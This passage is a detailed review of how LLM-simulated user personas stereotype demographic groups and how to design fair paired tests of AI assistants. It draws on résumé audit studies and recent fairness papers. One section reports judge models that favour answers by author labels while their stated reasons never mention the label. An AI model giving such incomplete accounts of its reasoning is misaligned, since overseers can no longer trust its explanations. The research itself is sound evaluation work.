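A second measure is how much the profiles within a group vary. Software converts each profile into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings, and then calculates the average distance between all pairs of lists. A low average means the model keeps producing similar profiles.

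The other 2023 paper, CoMPosT, by Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, added a measure of exaggeration. By this measure, a simulated person is a caricature if its text is easy to tell apart from the model's default writing and focuses more on the person's identity than on the topic. For example, a simulated Maria might answer a question about her electricity bill by talking about her heritage. GPT-4 was most prone to caricature when it simulated members of political or marginalised groups discussing general, uncontroversial topics.

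None of these measures detects stereotypes directly. A marked word may be accurate, since Hispanic people might well mention Spanish more often than white people do when describing themselves. A list of known stereotypes avoids this problem but misses anything that isn't on the list. When Cheng and colleagues used such a list, they found more of its words in AI-written descriptions than in human-written ones. These were all words that sound positive, such as "tall" and "athletic" for Black characters, so a filter for offensive language would not catch them.

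### How AI-written profiles compare with people's own descriptions

In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written profiles with what real people wrote about themselves. The 126 participants, all in the United States, answered six questions, such as what an average day was like and which values guided their decisions. The researchers then put the same questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, telling each model to answer as someone with a given participant's demographic attributes.

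Each model generated four profiles for every participant. The first prompt specified only race, the second added age, the third added gender, and the fourth added occupation, nationality and relationship status. This produced 1,512 profiles (126 participants × 3 models × 4 prompts).

The most distinctive words in people's own answers were similar across races and included "people", "work", "like" and "time". In the models' Hispanic profiles, the distinctive words included "heritage", "vibrant" and "abuela" (grandmother), and in their Black profiles, "resilience" and "atlanta". The white profiles had few such words. Race remained the main theme even when the model was also given the person's job and relationship status.

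Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also compared the style of the texts:

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment (Hispanic participants and profiles) | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Complexity of sentences | 0.656 | 1.717 |
| Variety of meaning | 1.910 | 1.713 |
| Unpredictability of wording | 1.276 | 1.267 |

The models' sentences were much more elaborate, and their Hispanic profiles were much more cheerful. Variety was about 10 per cent lower, while unpredictability differed by under 1 per cent, too little to matter much. The length of the human texts is also in doubt, which makes the comparison of style less certain. The paper gives a minimum of 500 words per answer, but few people could write 3,000 words in a survey that took at most half an hour.

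The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models. Every prompt specified the character's race, but none of the six questions to the participants mentioned it. People who write profiles of someone else are in a position more like the model's, and they stereotype too, as Turner and Turner's design students did when they imagined female iPhone users.

Cheng and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same prompts that other researchers had given people in an earlier study. That study had asked Black and white Americans to describe themselves and also to imagine being of a given race. Among the human-written descriptions, those of imagined Black people were the most stereotyped. The models' descriptions still contained more words from the stereotype list than the human-written ones.

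### Which prompt formats reduce stereotyping

The wording of the prompt makes a large difference. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, sampled 47 earlier papers and found nine common ways of telling a model whom to portray, each combining one of three ways of assigning the role with one of three ways of indicating the group.

The prompt can assign the role directly ("You are…"), in the third person ("Think of…"), or through a short interview in which the character has already answered questions about gender and race. It can indicate the demographic group with an ordinary description ("a Hispanic woman"), labelled categories ("a person of gender 'female'"), or only a title and surname ("Ms. Hernandez").

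Lutz and colleagues tried all nine on five open models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 32B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 3 27B. (8B means 8 billion parameters.) The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 combinations of race and gender. The texts for non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern characters tended to have more marked words and less variety than the texts for others.

Names and the interview format produced the fewest marked words in the self-descriptions from all five models. They also made the number of marked words vary less between groups. Lutz and colleagues measured this variation with the standard deviation and estimated the effect of each choice. For self-descriptions by Llama 3.3 70B, their estimates imply a standard deviation of 14.3 marked words with a direct, ordinary description, 9.0 with an interview, 8.4 with a name and 3.1 with both.

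The most striking effect was on language. Every prompt was in English, but when OLMo 2 32B was asked to think of, say, a Hispanic woman, 98.8 per cent of its self-descriptions were in another language. With the interview format, none were. A tester who wanted to check how an assistant helps such a user with her budget could end up testing how well it handles Spanish.

A model can use fewer marked words without portraying a group more accurately, because the group may just have less effect on its output. Lutz and colleagues' other task offers a partial check. They had the models answer 100 survey questions in character and measured how far the answers were from those of real members of the group. A perfect match would score 0, and random answers scored 0.25.

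OLMo 2 7B's opinions came closest to those of real people, with an average distance of 0.14 for ordinary descriptions in the direct format and 0.12 in the interview format. With names, the distance was 0.14 in every format. Names made this model's self-descriptions less stereotyped but did not make its opinions more realistic. Models also sometimes misread the names, and one that was given a surname associated with Black Americans described a history enthusiast from Paris. The evidence for using the interview format is better than the evidence for using names.

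Larger models were not reliably better. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B had the most marked words and the least variety, and on the survey both did worse than random answers. One reason is that they put almost all the probability on a single answer, whereas real members of a group disagree with one another.

### Accurate content, unconvincing people

People who know a group well can judge whether a profile seems true to them, which word counts can't measure. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, asked ten family carers and professionals to create and talk to personas of people with Down syndrome. Their system, Persona-L, gives a language model relevant material from publicly available sources, including accounts of people's lives, before the model answers.

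The participants found much of the content accurate. The personas used visual schedules and checklists and liked Taylor Swift, as did people the participants knew. But one participant called the result "just kind of one note", and others found it too cheerful and far too articulate. One said her stepbrother does like to help with cooking but would never say so. If a simulated user is too fluent, the test will not show the difficulties real users have explaining what they need.

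Another participant objected that she could not tell from "Down syndrome" whether the person had physical disabilities or trouble with speech. Young's objection to demographics is much the same.

Real data did not prevent stereotyping and in one case caused it. The accounts Wu and colleagues collected covered only people aged 10 to 40, so the system offered no ages above 40. Some participants took this to mean that people with Down syndrome die young, an outdated belief. Attempts to emphasise abilities could also go wrong. Participants liked descriptions such as "persistent" and "creative", but one had never known teamwork to be a strength of the children she worked with, and another thought most people with the condition would be unable to work as waiters.

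Wu and colleagues also built software to flag stereotyped sentences. On sentences about Down syndrome, it scored 99 per cent on a measure that combines the share of stereotypes it catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, but the test included only 34 such sentences. GPT-4 had written most of the Down syndrome material from 30 examples, so the test sentences probably resembled those in training. In the interviews, participants noticed subtle bias that the software had missed and thought some of its warnings were unnecessary.

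### Profiles from personality alone

To avoid demographic stereotypes, Young recommends leaving demographic descriptions out of personas, but a language model may put them back in. For *The Personality Trap* (2026), Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked each model to imagine the person behind each one. The questionnaires contained no demographic facts, but the prompt required the model to supply eight, including age, gender, race and sexual orientation.

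They then changed the answers to give every person the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour, and repeated the exercise. The first three columns of figures are for the original questionnaires.

| Model | Female | White | Non-binary | Non-binary with maximum psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90.8% | 88.6% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
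| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 99.0% | 29.2% | 88.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8% | 62.0% | 3.2% | 96.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Given the same 826 sets of answers, GPT-3.5 produced a population that was 91 per cent female, while Llama 3.2 3B produced one that was entirely male. The difference must therefore come from the models. No model made more than about 1 per cent of its characters Black, and none produced a Muslim or Jewish character. Generating more profiles would not correct these imbalances, because each model gave nearly the same proportions in all ten runs.

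The last column is more worrying, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made most of their characters with high psychoticism scores non-binary, and Amidei and colleagues knew of no research linking the two. The other three models barely showed this pattern. The change in the questionnaires was extreme, since the average psychoticism score had been only 0.85 out of 6, so ordinary profiles would probably show a much weaker effect.

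The models did reproduce personality well, as their characters' scores were close to the originals when they retook the questionnaire. A profile can therefore match the information the tester supplied and still have stereotyped demographics. A tester who wants a profile without demographic attributes should at least not ask the model for them. It is less clear how far a model would assume them anyway when it plays the person.

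### Evidence that points the other way

Not every study has found the kind of stereotyping it tested for. Psychologists have found that people tend to use more abstract language to describe behaviour that fits a stereotype. Someone who expects Germans to be punctual might say that one German "is punctual" but that another "arrived ten minutes late". Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, tested whether language models do the same.

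The researchers collected 710 pairs, each consisting of a group and a stereotype about it, from a Reddit discussion in which people described stereotypes that were true of themselves. Six models, three from the Llama family and three from Qwen 2.5, then wrote short texts about people who fitted the stereotype, people who did not, and people with an unrelated trait, such as a German who hates mice. The models wrote both as ordinary assistants and as 11 personas, such as a conservative or a baby boomer.

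On a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), texts about people who fitted the stereotype should have scored lowest. In texts from the ordinary assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B, the average was 3.00 for people who fitted the stereotype, 3.03 for people who did not and 3.04 for the unrelated trait. For Qwen 2.5 72B the figures were 2.99, 2.93 and 2.96, so texts about people who fitted the stereotype scored slightly higher than the others. The personas changed the wording but had little effect on how abstract it was.

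Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that all the texts were abstract enough to convey stereotypes. But the results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that this measure doesn't detect stereotyping in these models. The Reddit comments were full of stereotypes, so they should have been abstract, but at 3.35 they were more concrete than the models' texts.

Other studies have been more favourable to AI-written personas. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues cite one by Sethi and colleagues that found no significant linguistic bias in them, and one by Schuller and colleagues in which carefully prompted personas seemed as good to readers as those by human experts. But readers' approval is weak evidence against stereotyping, since stereotypes can make a persona feel authentic, as Marsden and Pröbster argued. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Salminen and colleagues, in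 which readers found AI-written personas informative and believable, but the researchers found biases in the characters' ages, occupations and problems.

The models in all these experiments date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better or worse. Amin, Salminen and colleagues (2025), in *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI*, reviewed 81 articles and found that 45 per cent contained no evaluation of the personas. About half relied on data from real users, and 32 per cent used only synthetic data. In some articles the same model wrote and evaluated the personas, and a model that associates Hispanic women with vibrant heritage may not flag a profile that does the same.

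## Do the criticisms hold when a demographic difference is what the test is about?

A designer who describes Maria as a 34-year-old Hispanic cleaner uses those facts to suggest how she will behave, and complaint 2 is that they are a poor guide. A fairness test instead varies her ethnicity to find out whether an assistant gives her worse advice because she is Hispanic. Her ethnicity doesn't have to explain how she thinks, so complaint 2 alone is not an objection to such a test. The complaint about stereotyping is harder to dismiss, because the model that plays Maria and the model that scores the answers can both reintroduce stereotypes.

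### The résumé experiment

The standard fairness test is a paired comparison of two users who differ in only one attribute. Economists used this method to test employers long before anyone tested AI assistants. For the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago.

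Earlier researchers had sent Black and white actors to apply for the same jobs. They matched the actors on details such as height, dialect and hairstyle, but other differences inevitably remained, and the actors knew what the study was about. Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided both problems by sending résumés instead of people. They adapted real résumés from job-search websites, sorted them into stronger and weaker ones, and usually sent two of each to an employer. They randomly chose one stronger and one weaker résumé to receive distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha Washington, and gave the other two names such as Emily Walsh.

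Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the applicants with white names (about 1 in 10) and 6.45 per cent of those with Black names (about 1 in 15). The names were assigned to résumés at random, so they must have caused the gap.

Individual employers treated the two groups equally in 88 per cent of cases, usually by calling nobody. They favoured the white names in about 8.4 per cent and the Black names in 3.5 per cent. A single set of applications would therefore have revealed very little, and a single pair of conversations with an assistant would also reveal very little.

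The gap also depended on the rest of the résumé. It was 2.3 percentage points for weaker résumés (8.50 against 6.19 per cent) and 4.1 points for stronger ones (10.79 against 6.70). A tester who compares Maria with a white cleaner in only one financial situation could likewise get an unusually small or large difference.

### What else a name signals

The main objection to this experiment is that names also signal social class. An employer might have rejected Lakisha because the name suggested a poor family, and might have treated a white applicant from a poor family the same way.

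Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether class explained the callbacks by using Massachusetts birth records, which include the mother's education. If it did, applications with names more common among the children of educated mothers should have received more callbacks. Within each of the four groups of names (Black and white, male and female), they received slightly fewer, although none of these correlations was statistically significant. Of the babies named Aisha, 77 per cent had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 31 per cent of those named Latonya. Yet 2.2 per cent of applications under the name Aisha received callbacks, compared with 9.1 per cent of those under Latonya. The test is weak because each group had at most nine names.

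It also measures the wrong thing, because employers act on what they believe about a name, not on birth records. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, asked 11,530 people in the United States what they associated with 1,000 names. Respondents thought people with Black and Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with white names. In one of the five surveys, respondents who also learned the person's degree still placed people with Black names in a lower class, though the gap was much smaller when the degree came from an Ivy League university.

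A tester who picks names to avoid signalling poverty may end up with a weaker signal of race. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found that people were less likely to recognise names as Black if, like Jalen or Nia, they were more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers.

When testing an assistant, the tester can reduce the confusion by giving both users the same job, pay and debts. Some confusion will probably remain, but it casts more doubt on why a gap exists than on whether it does. If users called Lakisha get worse advice, the gap is real even if the assistant is treating the name as a sign of poverty.

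### When a model writes the user's messages

Bertrand and Mullainathan could keep the résumés the same because they wrote them before adding the names. A simulated user writes its messages after receiving the profile, so changing the ethnicity in the profile can change what the user asks, how clearly it asks, and which facts it mentions. Simulated users therefore have the same weakness as the actors, who brought differences of their own to the interview.

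A tester can separate the two effects. Let S(g, m) be the average score of the assistant's answers when it has been told that the user belongs to group g and it receives the messages m. Let m_A and m_B be the messages the simulator writes for groups A and B. Then

total difference = S(A, m_A) − S(B, m_B)

direct difference = S(A, m_A) − S(B, m_A).

The total difference compares the groups when each uses its own messages. The direct difference compares them when both use the same messages, so only the stated identity changes. Subtracting the direct difference from the total difference leaves S(B, m_A) − S(B, m_B), the part that comes from the wording.

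In an invented example, a tester compares Maria with Emily, a white cleaner who has the same pay, rent and credit card debt. The assistant sees the user's name and ethnicity in its memory, and a judge scores its advice from 0 to 10.

| User in the assistant's memory | Messages | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Emily | written for Emily | 6.1 |
| Maria | written for Emily | 5.9 |
| Maria | written for Maria | 5.2 |

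The total difference is 0.9 (6.1 − 5.2) and the direct difference is 0.2 (6.1 − 5.9). The other 0.7 comes from how the simulator wrote each persona's messages. Perhaps it had Emily ask how to pay off a card at 27 per cent interest, but had Maria talk about her family and heritage without mentioning the interest rate. A tester who ran only the first and last rows might conclude that the assistant had a large bias, when most of the difference came from the simulator.

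The split depends on which messages the tester keeps. If Emily with Maria's messages scored 5.3, the direct difference would be only 0.1 (5.3 − 5.2). To measure a direct difference, the test must also give the assistant a cue to the user's identity besides the messages, such as a name in its memory. Without one, the assistant receives the same input for both users once the messages match, and any direct difference is chance.

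Small differences can arise by chance. If scores vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 1.5, a tester needs about 450 independent conversations per group before a difference of 0.2 is twice its standard error. Using the same messages for both users also reduces the number needed, because a hard question lowers both scores. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.8, about 90 pairs are enough.

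This split comes from economics. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, distinguish direct discrimination from total discrimination, which also includes the effects of unequal treatment at earlier stages. In an experiment very close to the invented example, they gave a language model résumés that were identical except for a male or female name and asked it to write recommendation letters. A man's letter might say that he "independently spearheaded" projects, and a woman's that she "reliably developed and maintained" software.

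The researchers then recruited 296 hiring managers, who each rated four candidates. Some candidates were men with letters written for men, some were women with the same letters but the name and pronouns changed, and some were women with letters written for women. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Likelihood of progressing | Expected wage |
|---|---|---|
| Total: men with men's letters, women with women's letters | 0.286 | 0.314 |
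| Due to the letters: women with men's letters, women with women's letters | 0.266 | 0.427 |

The letters accounted for nearly all of the gap in the likelihood of progressing. They accounted for more than the whole wage gap, because managers offered women slightly more than men when the letters were the same, though this difference was not significant.

Bohren and colleagues also scored the letters for language about ability, leadership and similar qualities, but these scores explained almost none of the gap. A tester therefore probably can't correct for a biased simulator by counting stereotyped words in its messages. Running the middle row of the Emily and Maria table is more reliable.

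Earlier studies had found similar differences in letters written by people, so the model's letters represented something that happens to real applicants. But a simulated user's messages deserve the same trust only if real users in each group write that way.

### Why fixed messages can mislead too

Real groups may well write differently, in which case a test with fixed messages will miss a problem that users have. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people to complete online shopping tasks, such as returning an order, by chatting with an AI agent. Everyone drew from the same 18 tasks but used their own words. The agent, GPT-4o, succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4 per cent of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The gap remained significant after the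 researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the task.

This is a total difference of 11.2 percentage points between real people. If the researchers had written one set of messages and changed only the customer's stated race, they would have tested the effect of stated race instead and might have found no difference. The experiment can't show how much of the gap came from dialect itself, since participants may also have differed in which details they gave or when they gave up. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

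Bohren and colleagues describe an imaginary clinic in which the two approaches give opposite results. A nurse records each patient's medical history, and a doctor reads the notes and decides whether to recommend cancer screening. When the notes are identical, the doctor recommends screening slightly less often for white patients. But the nurse describes white patients' histories in more serious language, so among patients who report the same history, the doctor recommends it slightly more often for white patients. Both findings are correct, because a researcher can count two patients as equal if they have the same notes or if they report the same history.

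A tester faces the same choice, and can count Maria and Emily as equal when they send the same words or when they have the same debts and want the same help. The second definition is closer to what users care about, but it requires messages that real members of each group might send. When a simulator has written the messages and nobody has compared them with real ones, the direct difference is the safer figure to report, because the remaining 0.7 could reflect either a real disadvantage or the simulator's stereotype.

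### Three aims of a test

Detecting unequal treatment is only one reason to use test profiles. The complaints apply differently to the other two.

A tester may also want to find harm to particular users. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. Of its 100 profiles, 30 each describe people at high, medium and low risk, and 10 describe people at no risk. These proportions are very different from those among chatbot users in general, but they don't need to match, because developers should fix a chatbot that encourages even one of these simulated users to harm themselves.

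*SAGE* (2025), a system for simulating customers, similarly uses attributes to stress-test an agent rather than to reproduce the make-up of a population.

The third aim is to estimate average quality, for example how well a budgeting assistant will serve its users next month. This is the most demanding of the three aims because the profiles have to match the real users in their proportions and their behaviour.

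| Complaint | Detecting unequal treatment | Finding harm | Estimating average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stereotypes | Changes | Carries over | Carries over |
| 2. Demographics don't explain behaviour | Lapses | Carries over | Carries over |
| 3. Behavioural detail is lost | Lapses if messages are fixed | Carries over | Carries over |
| 4. No check against real users | Changes | Changes | Carries over, but testers can run the check |
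| 5. Few people fit the description | Mostly lapses | Mostly lapses | Carries over |

### Complaint 1: the reader is now a model

Designers worried about what people would infer from a persona, but the main readers of a test profile are models: the simulated user, the assistant and the judge. A fairness test is meant to detect whether the assistant stereotypes Maria, but its measurement is wrong if the simulated user or the judge stereotypes her.

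Giving the simulator less information about a character can limit stereotyping. Belli and colleagues left race out of their profiles and withheld the characters' names from the simulator because they feared stereotyped behaviour. This is sensible for finding harm, but the test then can't show whether chatbots respond differently to suicidal users of different races.

Another way is to choose the attributes before a model writes anything. In *Tag-First* (Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez, 2025), software draws each attribute at random, using probabilities the tester has set, and a language model then turns the list into a description. The model can't make all the nurses women, because the software has already chosen each person's job and gender. But the model can still add stereotypes when it writes the description. It also discards combinations that it rates as contradictory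 or highly improbable, and it might reject a male nurse more often than a female one.

The judge is harder to protect from stereotypes. Turner and Turner note that stereotypes influence even people who would deny it, and judge models behave similarly. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of answers with invented labels about each answer's origin, then swapped the labels. The judges favoured answers labelled as the work of an educated author, and their written reasons hardly ever mentioned the label. When the labels gave dates, GPT-4o's choices between factual answers shifted by 30 percentage points towards whichever answer was marked 2025 instead of 1950, and its reasons never mentioned the date.

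These labels described the author of an answer, whereas a test profile describes the person who asked the question. The judges were also older models. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a judge's explanation as proof that it ignored Maria's ethnicity. A better check is to have the judge score the same answer twice, once with "Hispanic" in the profile and once with "white".

The tester can also give the judge only the profile details it needs, which in Maria's case include her credit card debt but not her ethnicity. Even then, the judge won't be neutral. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned judges given no profile agreed more closely with white annotators than with Black or Asian ones, and more closely with college-educated annotators than with less educated ones. Much of this leaning cancels out in a paired comparison, because the same judge scores both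 answers, but it doesn't cancel out in an estimate of average quality.

Some fairness tests give the judge demographic information on purpose. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), a model responds to a scenario about two equally qualified candidates, and the judge records which one the response favours. The judge's instructions identify candidate A as the one from the historically privileged group. The paper concedes that this could prime the judge but argues that it doesn't change which candidate the response favours. This argument is convincing when the response clearly picks one candidate, but less so when the response is vague. The tester could avoid the risk by giving the judge only the letters A and B and matching them to the groups afterwards.

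When a question has a known answer, the tester needs neither the simulator nor the judge. In one experiment in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), the user states an identity, gives an answer to a multiple-choice question and asks whether it is correct. The model may reply only "Yes" or "No", and the question and answer stay the same for every identity, so software can count the errors. Few people ask an assistant for help in this form, so the test is more precise but less realistic.

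### The other four complaints

Complaint 2 stops applying only when the test is for unequal treatment. When the aim is to find harm, the relevant facts are mostly about a person's circumstances and behaviour. Maria's main risk is her card debt, and her ethnicity is a poor guide to whether she has any. Belli and colleagues' profiles do include age and gender, but they also specify the person's history of suicidal thoughts, social isolation and willingness to disclose. When the aim is to measure average quality, demographic attributes can help a tester match the proportions of different groups, but they don't show how people in those groups use the assistant.

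The design fault described in complaint 3 can be useful in a test. Turner and Turner cite research on attempts to make personas ethnically inclusive. These attempts could produce users who had different skin colours but were otherwise bland and alike. A designer learns little from such characters, but a paired comparison needs two users who are alike in everything except the attribute under test.

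The criticism applies again once the simulated user has to hold a conversation. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, describe how simulated users tend to cooperate and pursue the task, and rarely become frustrated or lose interest as real users do. If real people in one group give up sooner after a bad answer, a simulator that never gives up will hide the difference. Jeong and colleagues could make a model behave more like a user by altering its internal activity, but this sometimes exaggerated the behaviour and overrode the individual profile.

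Complaint 4 was that nobody can check a persona against real users. Bertrand and Mullainathan only had to show that employers would read Lakisha Washington's name as Black, not that she existed or was typical of anyone. So they asked 30 people in Chicago about each name and dropped the names that failed, such as Jerome. A fairness test of an assistant needs the same kind of check on the cues it uses to signal a demographic group.

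When the aim is to find harm, the tester can read the conversation and see what the assistant did. It remains unclear whether a real person might have written the user's side. Clinicians rated the realism of the *VERA-MH* conversations, but Belli and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from these ratings because it isn't clear what the conversations should resemble. Therapy transcripts, which clinicians know best, are a poor model for how people talk to chatbots.

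Complaint 4 applies in full to average quality, but testers can check whether the simulation is wrong, which Chapman and Milham said the makers of personas had not done. Seshadri and colleagues ran such a check. On tasks that the agent never completed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8 per cent of real Americans. On tasks that it completed 60 per cent of the time with simulated users, it succeeded with only 39.0 per cent. The average error was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 percentage points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7). With the same agent and the full set of 115 tasks, the success rate was 67.0 per cent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

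*Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems* (Ma, 2026) proposes a more modest check, recording each simulated user's choices and comparing them with its profile. This can reveal when a simulated Maria ignores her budget, but not whether real people in her position would behave as the profile describes.

Complaint 5 matters least for the first two aims. A paired comparison can show that an assistant treats Maria worse than Emily even if only 750 users in a million resemble Maria, though the result may not hold for other Hispanic users. A rare combination of attributes may also expose a dangerous failure, but the combination still has to be possible. Belli and colleagues assigned most attributes at random and independently of one another, then had clinicians check the finished list.

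An estimate of average quality depends on how many people each profile represents. Suppose the scores of 6.1 and 5.2 from the invented example were accurate for two groups of real users, and the first group made up 90 per cent of them. The average user would get advice scoring 6.01 (0.9 × 6.1 + 0.1 × 5.2). A test with equal numbers of Emilys and Marias would give an average of 5.65. The difference between the groups is 0.9 in both cases, so the equal split does not distort a fairness test, but it understates average quality.

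## Which facts about a user change what an assistant does?

The gap between Emily's and Maria's scores in the last example was invented. In most tests of real assistants, a name alone has changed very little, but an explicit statement about the user, their writing style or a few remembered facts can change more. The effect also depends on the request. Recent assistants seem to vary their suggestions for books and holidays more readily than their advice about salaries.

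Much of the newest evidence comes from a small experiment in 2026, in which a single author tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. The author first asked the models to invent characters, who turned out heavily stereotyped. Surgeons and chief executives were men, nurses were women, and housekeepers were often called Maria. A character named José earned about $42,000 and one named Wei about $111,000. The author then gave some of the same names to users asking for help, to see whether the stereotypes affected the answers. The author reported few sample sizes, so most of the results need to be checked in larger tests.

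### A stated identity

The clearest cue is a statement such as "I am a woman". In the 2026 experiment, the models tailored their advice to women when the user made this statement. Without it, they gave the same answer whether the request was signed "Emily" or "Michael". Two testers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same assistant if one describes the user as a woman and the other only calls her Emily.

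Tailored advice can be fair, since someone who mentions her gender may want the assistant to take it into account. Giving some users less accurate answers is harder to defend. In 2024, Poole-Dayan and colleagues reported that language models gave worse answers to users with less education and to non-native speakers of English. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

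*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) cites studies from 2025 and 2026 in which models kept making stereotyped inferences about users despite what those users had explicitly told them. For example, if a simulated Maria says she has a degree in accounting, an assistant may still explain compound interest to her as if she had never heard of it. A tester can check for this by having the simulated user state a fact that conflicts with the stereotype.

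### A name

Names are a more natural cue, because some chatbots store them. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ChatGPT treated users differently because of their names. The paper defines first-person fairness as fairness towards the person using the chatbot. Most earlier research had studied fairness towards other people, such as job applicants whose résumés a model ranks.

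The OpenAI researchers took the first message from a real conversation and generated new answers to it as if the user had a different name. They did not replay whole conversations, because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next. Since the message was the same for every name, the study measured the direct effect of the name on the answer. It covered six models, two genders, four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and millions of conversations. About a third of the messages fell into 66 common tasks, such as writing a résumé.

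A judge model then looked for three kinds of difference. It rated the quality of the answers, including accuracy and clarity. It also compared pairs of answers for harmful stereotypes, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. Finally, it searched thousands of answers for features that were more common in answers to one group, such as simpler language.

The second measure has to allow for chance, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same person. Someone who asks for "ECE" projects might mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT sometimes suggested one and sometimes the other, and the proportions varied with the name. Yet when the researchers changed "5" projects to "some" projects, the difference between the names disappeared. They therefore calculated a net rate:

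net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it.

If Mary gets education and John gets engineering in 5 per cent of pairs, and the reverse happens in 4 per cent, the net rate is 1 per cent.

Eloundou and colleagues found no significant difference in response quality between genders or races. Across randomly chosen English messages, the judge found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1 per cent of pairs. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks. It was above 2 per cent when users asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, for a story, but stayed below 1 per cent on every task for the other models.

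These results do not contradict the 2024 finding about less educated and non-native users. A first name is weak evidence of someone's education or command of English, so an assistant could treat Mary and John equally well and still give worse answers to people who say they left school early.

The judge generally found fewer harmful stereotypes for race than for gender. One exception was restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. The evidence on race is weaker, however, because the judge's ratings matched human ratings less closely than they did for gender.

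The researchers measured bias before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for preferred answers, in four models and tasks. Bias was 3 to 12 times greater before this stage. When asked "What is 44:4", the earlier version of GPT-4o mini told a user named Melissa about adults and infants, and a user named Anthony about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. After reinforcement learning, it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

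Such low rates are hard to detect in a small test. Suppose 0.5 per cent of pairs fit a stereotype and 0.4 per cent reverse it. A tester would need about 36,000 independent pairs before the net rate of 0.1 per cent was twice its standard error. If 3 per cent of story pairs fitted the stereotype and 1 per cent reversed it, about 400 pairs would be enough. A tester with a limited budget should therefore start with open-ended requests, such as stories.

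The 2026 experiment shows why small samples are a problem. The author asked about chest symptoms under names including Emily, Greg, Jamal, Lakisha, Wei and Maria. In all 40 responses, the models took the symptoms seriously and recommended medical evaluation. By the usual rule of thumb, zero failures in 40 responses is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 7 per cent. With around seven responses for each name, the rate for any one name could be over a third. The result is still useful because it rules out a model that dismisses most women or most Black users.

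In the same experiment, users named José, Wei, Emily and Lakisha asked for help with a budget. The models based their advice to all four on an assumed income of $4,000 a month, or $48,000 a year. This is close to the fictional José's income but less than half of the fictional Wei's, so the models had not applied the invented incomes to the users.

Equal treatment of this kind can still produce bad advice. Maria earns between $1,900 and $2,700 a month and has a credit card to pay off before she saves. If an assistant told her to save a tenth of $4,000, she would have to set aside $400 a month, while a tenth of her real pay is $190 to $270. A paired comparison of Maria and Emily would find no difference, because the assistant would make the same mistake with both.

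### A writing style

A test that changes only the user's name cannot detect differences caused by how people write, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge. Writing style may have contributed to the lower success rate that Seshadri and colleagues found for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

In the 2026 experiment, the author asked for a book recommendation in two styles, one enthusiastic with an emoji and the other blunt. The model was more likely to recommend romance and romantic comedies in response to the enthusiastic message, and science fiction and thrillers in response to the blunt one. When the author asked what it had inferred about the enthusiastic user, the model consistently answered that the user was probably a woman, and sometimes gave the emojis or the writing style as the reason. Its travel suggestions mentioned safety and wellness more often to users who wrote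 in a feminine style, and adventure, surfing and nightlife more often to those who wrote in a masculine style, even when the destinations were similar.

The author accepted that gender might not explain these results. A cheerful message may suggest that the person wants a cheerful book. To separate the two explanations, a tester could have a man and a woman each send both the enthusiastic message and the blunt one. If the recommendations varied with style for both stated genders, the assistant would probably be responding to tone. If they varied with stated gender when the style was the same, gender would have its own effect.

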